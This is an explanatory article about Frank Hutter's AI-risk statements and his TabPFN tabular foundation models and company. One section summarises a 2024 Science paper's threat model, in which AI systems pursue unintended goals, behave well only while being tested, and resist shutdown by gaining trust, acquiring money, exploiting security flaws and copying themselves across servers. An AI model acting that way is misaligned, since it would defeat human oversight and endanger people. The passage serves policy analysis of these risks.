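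By signing, Hutter said publicly, under his professional title, that extinction from AI is a serious enough possibility to deserve attention from governments. The organisers wanted, in part, to make it widely known that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. They kept the text short so that people who disagreed about other things could sign it, including people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50%. His signature therefore does not show how likely he thinks extinction is, when he thinks it might happen, or which policies he favours.

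### The argument in *Science*

Hutter put his name to a much more detailed case a year later. He is one of the 25 authors of a paper that *Science* published on 20 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. The argument that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, put forward has roughly five steps:

1. AI may soon exceed human abilities in many critical areas. Investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these trends amount to about a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. There is no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level.
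2. Companies are trying to make these systems autonomous, so that they can pursue goals and act in the world.
3. Developers do not yet know how to make sure that the goals are the intended ones. The reward used in training usually captures only part of what people want, and the training data never cover every situation. Some people might also give a system harmful goals on purpose.
4. People may be unable to stop a capable system with harmful goals. It could gain people's trust, acquire money, exploit security flaws and copy itself across servers, as computer worms do. Companies and armies might also hand over control willingly, because checking an AI's decisions is expensive and their competitors may not bother.
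5. Society is not preparing fast enough. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early.

The paper therefore concluded that unchecked progress could lead to large-scale loss of life and even human extinction, and that governments and companies should act before the danger is obvious.

The premise about goals is better supported than the more speculative one about losing control. It rests on a known problem in training, where systems follow the literal reward and miss its purpose. Computer worms show that software can spread against people's wishes, but not that an AI system could combine persuasion, hacking and long-term planning well enough to defeat everyone trying to stop it. Bengio and his co-authors wrote "may" and "could" at this point, which is enough for their argument, because the possible loss is so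 large that even a modest probability would justify a good deal of preparation. Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to argue that the probability is tiny, or that the proposed measures would not reduce it or would be too burdensome.

The premise about autonomy has become easier to accept since 2024. The paper described the systems of that time as having limited autonomy, but the code-editing agents that Hutter's group tested in 2026 ran their own experiments.

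### What the authors asked for

Bengio and colleagues' largest demand was that major technology companies and public funders spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This would fund better tests, as well as work to make AI systems more honest, more predictable in new situations and easier to understand in their internal workings. Existing tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability, but they cannot reliably rule one out, since a system that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one. A system might also behave well only because it is being tested.

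Because of this weakness in testing, regulators might not be able to prove in time that a system is dangerous. The authors therefore argued that its developers should have to show that the risk is acceptable. Developers would do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as aviation and medical device companies already do. Governments would set the limits on risk and hire experts to check the case. Outside auditors would have access to a leading system from the start of its development, including permission to train it further to find hidden abilities. The authors also wanted protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of incidents and legal liability for harm that developers could have foreseen and prevented. They thought governments should be ready to require licences for exceptionally capable systems or halt their development.

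Nobody knew how fast AI would advance, so Hutter and his co-authors proposed rules that take effect automatically when systems reach certain abilities and relax if progress slows. Until such rules exist, they argued, companies should publish "if-then" commitments stating what they will do if they find a particular dangerous ability.

The strictest scrutiny would apply to the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Bengio and his co-authors wanted to spare low-risk academic research from needless bureaucracy. Most of the AutoML work in Freiburg would presumably count as low-risk, since choosing a classifier for a table with a few thousand rows is very different from training a leading language model.

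### Present harms and future ones

A common objection is that warnings like these draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Urs Gasser, who studies the governance of digital technology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), raised it against the pause letter in a 2023 TUM interview, *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help*. He was concerned that talk of a future general AI distracts people from the risks of current systems. The objection is serious because attention and regulators' time are limited, and algorithmic discrimination already harms people.

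Bengio and colleagues replied that this is a false choice. They wrote that misinformation and discrimination are already evident, and that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. This is convincing for much of their programme. Incident reports, outside audits and liability would help people treated unfairly by faulty systems today. Gasser also favoured a technical inspection agency for AI. The reply is less convincing for measures aimed only at future systems, such as tests for self-replication, which compete for the same experts and money. The one-third target would ease that competition if funders met it, since it covers ethical use as well as safety, and the research list includes methods to reduce bias.

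### "AI that builds and improves AI"

Co-writing a paper is a stronger commitment than signing a one-sentence statement, because authors normally answer for the whole text. Hutter's co-authorship is good evidence that he accepted the paper's main argument and thought its demands reasonable, but weaker evidence that he agreed with any particular line. Its authors called it a short consensus paper, and people writing by consensus usually accept some wording they would not have chosen. Hutter is listed fourteenth, and there is no public record of which parts he wrote or argued over.

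In a passage close to Hutter's own work, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "progress in AI also enables faster AI progress", and gave the automation of programming, data collection and chip design as examples. They later named the potential to "progress explosively" as one of the things that set advanced AI apart from other technologies. On its university home page, Hutter's laboratory describes its work as developing "AI that builds and improves AI". There the phrase is a technical restatement of AutoML, and the stated purpose is to give everyone access to good machine learning.

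How much the two descriptions overlap depends on the tool. The models that Auto-sklearn produces do not build a better Auto-sklearn. Methods that tune or redesign the training of large neural networks are closer to what the *Science* paper describes, because they can make the next general model cheaper or more capable. Hutter's Consolidator Grant project, Deep Learning 2.0, is of this kind, and so are the agents that edit training code.

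This does not make his position inconsistent, because the paper did not call on researchers to stop improving AI, and some AutoML research serves goals that the paper supports, such as fairness. However, his published statements do not make clear whether he thinks automating AI research adds to the danger and, if so, where he would draw the line.

At the AutoML school in Dortmund in July 2026, which emphasized language-model agents, Vanschoren told participants that "the future of AutoML is agentic", according to ELLIS. Niki van Stein, another speaker, expected researchers to compete over who has the best generator of new search algorithms. Two months later, the fifth AutoML conference offered a tutorial on language models as the new search operator.

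Hutter's own statements on AI risk from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. His keynote in Dortmund was about foundation models for tabular data. ELLIS (2026) lists him as an organiser of two sessions at its meeting in Paris on 8 December 2026, one on tabular foundation models and one on training open-source foundation models in Europe.

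## Tabular foundation models and Prior Labs

Auto-sklearn has to find and tune suitable models for every new table. Since 2021 Hutter's group has worked on a different approach, in which a single neural network learns in advance how to make predictions from tables and needs no tuning for a new one. A model that is pretrained once and then applied to many tables is called a tabular foundation model. The group's model, TabPFN, became the main product of Hutter's company, Prior Labs.

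### Why decision trees stayed ahead

Deep learning transformed image recognition and language processing years before it had much success with tables, where the best method was usually gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts rows by simple questions, such as whether a customer's income is above 40,000 euros. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used implementations.

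The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) lists several reasons why tree-based models suit tables. They can use categories directly, cope well with noise and missing values, and train quickly. They also handle outcomes that change abruptly, because a single split can represent a jump that a neural network tends to smooth over. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared the two approaches after extensive tuning and found that trees were still ahead on medium-sized tables, even without counting their faster training.

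Neural networks also could not learn from tables as one huge collection, the way they could from text. A word means much the same in different documents, but a 7 may be a dose in one table and a number of bedrooms in another. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that this variety leads to many small, separate datasets. On OpenML, 76% of datasets had fewer than 10,000 rows.

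### Learning to predict from invented tables

Hutter's group got around the shortage of data by generating it. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the prior-data fitted network (PFN), which works as follows:

1. Write a program that generates random datasets. The distribution it draws from is the prior, an assumption about what datasets tend to look like.
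2. Draw a dataset and hide the labels of some rows. The label is the value to predict, such as whether a patient has a disease.
3. Show the network the whole dataset and have it predict the hidden labels. Adjust its weights so that the true labels get higher probabilities, then repeat with new datasets, millions of times in the later versions.
4. Fix the weights. To use the network, give it a real table with some labelled and some unlabelled rows, and read off the predictions after one pass.

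The network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Its central operation, attention, updates each item's representation with information from other items, weighted according to their content. In the original PFN, each item is a row. Unlabelled rows attend only to labelled ones, so they cannot influence each other's predictions. Learning from examples in the input without changing the network's weights is called in-context learning. Language models do this when a prompt includes a few solved problems.

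Let D be the labelled rows, x the known columns of another row and y its true label. The network, with weights θ, gives that label the probability q_θ(y | x, D). The training loss is the average of the negative logarithm of this probability over datasets from the prior:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D \cup \{(x,y)\} \sim p(\mathcal{D})}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\big]$$

Müller and colleagues proved that this loss can also take another form:

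$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

Here p(· | x, D) is the Bayesian prediction. It averages the predictions of all the data-generating mechanisms in the prior, weighting each by how plausible it is given D. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The constant does not depend on θ, so lowering the loss brings the network closer, on average, to the Bayesian prediction. The network matches that prediction exactly if it is flexible enough to represent it and training finds the minimum.

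An invented example shows why nobody has to calculate the Bayesian average. Suppose the prior generates two types of dataset equally often, one with 80% positive labels and one with 20%, and the other columns carry no information. The network sees two positive labels and one negative. By Bayes' rule, there is an 80% chance that the dataset is of the first type, so the next label is positive with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The next label is therefore positive in about 68% of the synthetic datasets that look like this. Any other prediction has a higher average loss, so training pushes the network towards 68%.

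The proof covers only datasets from the prior. How well a PFN does on hospital records depends on how closely its synthetic data resemble them, which can only be determined by testing on real data. Müller and colleagues first tested a PFN on Gaussian processes, statistical models whose exact Bayesian predictions are known in simple cases. The PFN's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. In a harder case without an exact solution, it was more accurate than two standard approximations and over 200 times faster. The real tables used to test PFNs, however, had only 30 training rows each.

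### The first TabPFN

*TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to tables with up to 1,000 training rows and was presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2023. Its main contribution was a better prior. Half the synthetic datasets came from random neural networks and half from structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some noise. To generate a dataset from a causal model, the program draws a random graph of causes and effects, sends random numbers through it, and picks some variables as columns and one as the label. Simple graphs are more likely than complicated ones. TabPFN predicts as if a process of this kind had produced the data, but it does not work out what causes what in a real table.

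Training took 20 hours on eight graphics processors and used about 9.2 million synthetic datasets. The group then tested TabPFN on 18 real, purely numerical datasets without missing values, each with at most 100 columns and ten classes. It took 0.6 seconds per dataset on a graphics processor, while its rivals had an hour for tuning and training. Its average rank was 2.9, against 4.0 for AutoGluon, an AutoML system that combines many models, 4.5 for Auto-sklearn 2.0, and 4.9 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree method.

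TabPFN was weaker on tables with categories or missing values, which are common in practice. Hollmann and colleagues foresaw no strongly negative effects on society. But they expected such an easy tool to spread the use of machine learning, and they called for more work on its fairness and robustness.

### The *Nature* paper

The second version, which *Nature* published on 8 January 2025, removed most of these restrictions. It handled categories, missing values and regression (predicting numbers instead of classes). The group trained it for two weeks on around 100 million synthetic datasets. In its new architecture, the network represents individual cells or small groups of them, and information flows first along each row and then down each column, so the order of the rows and columns makes no difference.

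Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets with up to 10,000 rows, 500 columns and ten classes. They compared it with random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost, LightGBM, linear models, support vector machines and simple neural networks. They tuned the hyperparameters of each of these methods by random search for up to four hours, and repeated every comparison with ten different splits into training and test data. The table shows the results for TabPFN and CatBoost, the strongest of the other methods. Scores are scaled for each dataset so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

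| Task | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.875 |

With its default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds for classification and 4.8 for regression, and it beat all these rivals even after they had been tuned for four hours. The claimed speed-ups of 5,140 and 3,000 times come from comparing those running times with the four hours. A lead of 0.13 in score is 13% of the distance between the worst and best methods, which may be a small difference in accuracy if all the methods do well. CatBoost also beat TabPFN on some individual datasets.

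AutoGluon was harder to beat. In classification, default TabPFN scored 0.939 against AutoGluon's 0.914, even when AutoGluon had four hours. In regression, the paper reports a win only for a tuned combination of several TabPFN models, which took five minutes.

The speed-ups also leave out prediction time. Trees do most of their computation during training, while TabPFN uses the training rows for each prediction. On a table with 10,000 rows and ten columns, TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to predict one new case, and CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. The difference would matter to a bank that checks every card payment. Hollmann and colleagues also advised that trees or AutoGluon would probably do better on larger tables and on regression problems with many abrupt changes.

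### Larger tables and newer versions

Later versions mostly raised the size limits. The table gives the recommended limits and model sizes from Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Where two sizes appear, the first is for classification and the second for regression.

| Version | Date | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN | July 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
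| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 and 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 and 10 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 and 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Prior Labs' documents are not always consistent about the limits on dataset size. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gives a limit of 50,000 rows for that version, and the *Changelog* (2026) gives limits of 200 columns for TabPFN-3 and up to 20,000 for TabPFN-3.5. The second version of TabPFN was much smaller than the first, so its gains cannot have come from size. Léo Grinsztajn, first author on *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026), had helped show four years earlier that tree-based models still outperformed deep learning on tabular data.

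TabPFN-3.5 doubles the width of the network and uses synthetic data that more closely resembles difficult business tables, such as those with thousands of product codes. It also gives the network each value's rank within its column, so a very skewed column looks the same as its logarithm. A faster version is somewhat less accurate, and a "Thinking" version uses more computation on each table. Prior Labs reported that its models ranked first on seven benchmarks. The win rates below compare its best model on each benchmark with the strongest rivals.

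| Benchmark | What it covers | Against best rival foundation model | Against best other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabArena | Standard tables | 57% | 96% |
| BeyondArena | Harder and larger tables | 83% | 79% |
| STRABLE | Names, addresses and other text | 98% | 98% |
| MulTaBench | Tables with text or images | 90% | 95% |
| RelArena-α | Several linked tables | 57% | 71% |
| TALENT | 300 varied datasets | 80% | 91% |
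| ScoringBench | Predicted probability distributions | 78% | 91% |

These are the company's own figures, and the very high win rates on STRABLE and MulTaBench come from comparisons that exclude rivals released after those benchmarks' papers. The 57% on TabArena, against a version of Google's TabFM, is probably the most informative number. In several rows, the best conventional rival was a tuned neural network, so boosted trees now sometimes lose to ordinary networks as well as to foundation models.

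### How general are they?

In *The foundation model revolution for tabular data*, a talk at a Python conference, Hutter (2026) described a shift from models made for one dataset to foundation models. The usual evidence for this shift is TabArena, a public leaderboard that Hutter helped create, which has 51 datasets. Its test rows are a random sample from the same pool as the training rows, which researchers call IID ("independent and identically distributed") data.

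Random test samples often don't suit real applications. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker and colleagues (2026) describe two people working with the same payment records. One wants to find fraud among past payments, so a random test sample is fair. The other wants to stop fraud in new payments and has to predict it from past ones. A third kind of task is to predict for a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital.

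To test all three, Purucker and his co-authors built BeyondArena from 142 datasets, hand-picked from 1,128 candidates. They compared three open foundation models, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight conventional methods. Foundation models were clearly best on half the datasets, matched the best conventional method on another 20%, and clearly lost on the other 42. A further analysis, which included TabPFN-3, linked their weaker results to training sets of more than 100,000 rows and to test data from unseen groups. Predicting the future was not a significant handicap once the analysis accounted for size.

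The conventional methods in the comparison had only 25 random configurations for tuning, which may have limited their performance, while the foundation models were not fine-tuned. The way the benchmark prepared some grouped data also put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage.

Hutter supervised Purucker's work on the project. Four of its ten authors, including Hutter and Purucker, are affiliated with Prior Labs, and two others helped develop a rival, TabICLv2. The Prior Labs affiliations make the unfavourable findings more credible, since the company had no interest in showing that its models fail on large tables, but they also mean that the benchmarks are not independent of the company. Two of TabArena's four maintainers are affiliated with Prior Labs, although SAP (2026) called TabArena and BeyondArena "external" when it advertised TabPFN-3.5.

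TabPFN-3.5 narrowed the gaps, but in Prior Labs' own tests on BeyondArena, tuned neural networks still led on grouped, future-prediction and large datasets. On grouped and future-prediction datasets with tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods. For some grouped datasets, however, Prior Labs departed from the benchmark's usual procedure and gave its models each row's group.

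Tests from outside Hutter's circle gave broadly similar results. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models were the most accurate family, but trees and tuned neural networks were close behind and were often the better choice when training compute or prediction time mattered. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion, stated in their title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

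*Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) found that Google's TabFM predicted changes in company earnings more accurately than several tree models and a fine-tuned language model. Training on synthetic data is an advantage here because TabFM cannot have memorised the companies' later results. The study covers a single task and did not compare TabFM with TabPFN, so it is stronger evidence for the general approach than for Hutter's model.

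Competition has also become much stronger. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* describes a model that, like TabPFN, learns from synthetic tables and predicts in one pass. NVIDIA (2026) announced Kumo Tabular two weeks after TabPFN-3.5 came out. In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that Amazon's new model ranked first among single models on TabArena. Prior Labs had claimed first place there in September, but the two claims may refer to different dates or different definitions of a single model.

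### What users may do with TabPFN

TabPFN's code is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the weights of recent versions have separate licences. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* calls the terms for that version "permissive for research and internal evaluation". According to its model card, commercial or production use requires a paid licence. The TabPFN-3.5 weights have their own new licence. Amazon, by contrast, released Mitra-v2's weights under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

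Researchers can download TabPFN-3.5 and its fast version. The Thinking version, which produced the best results on four of the seven benchmarks, is available through the company's online service, so outsiders can test its predictions but cannot inspect the model.

### Prior Labs and SAP

Hutter founded Prior Labs in Freiburg with Noah Hollmann, a lead author of the TabPFN papers, and Sauraj Gambhir. Sources date the founding to December 2024 or January 2025. The *Nature* paper of 8 January already lists the company among its authors' affiliations, which fits the earlier date slightly better. The company raised 9 million euros in February 2025.

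SAP, the German business software company, agreed to buy Prior Labs in May 2026 and completed the purchase by 17 July. Constantin (2026), in *Why SAP bet €1bn on Prior Labs*, quoted SAP's AI strategy chief, Sean Kask: "Every software company has to become an AI company, or they'll perish." SAP's customers keep much of their data in tables and want to predict things like late payments and the risk that a supplier will fail. SAP already had its own tabular models, called SAP-RPT, and now offers them alongside TabPFN.

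Schwarzwälder Bote's *Milliarden-Investition geplant* (2026) reports that SAP plans to invest more than a billion euros in Prior Labs over four years. The companies did not disclose the purchase price, and some outlets confused it with the planned investment. Dobler's *SAP kauft Prior Labs* (2026), for example, reported that SAP was paying a billion euros for the company. SAP says the investment is intended to turn Prior Labs into a leading research laboratory for business data, and that Prior Labs will continue to operate independently.

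At the time of the agreement, the University of Freiburg reported that TabPFN had been downloaded more than 3 million times and that SAP intended to continue its open-source strategy. That intention can be interpreted in different ways, since under the licences SAP could keep the code open while charging businesses for the weights.

In October 2026 the publisher Axel Springer announced that Hutter had won that year's German AI Award. He still holds his fellowship in Tübingen and his professorship in Freiburg, where a substitute is standing in for him.
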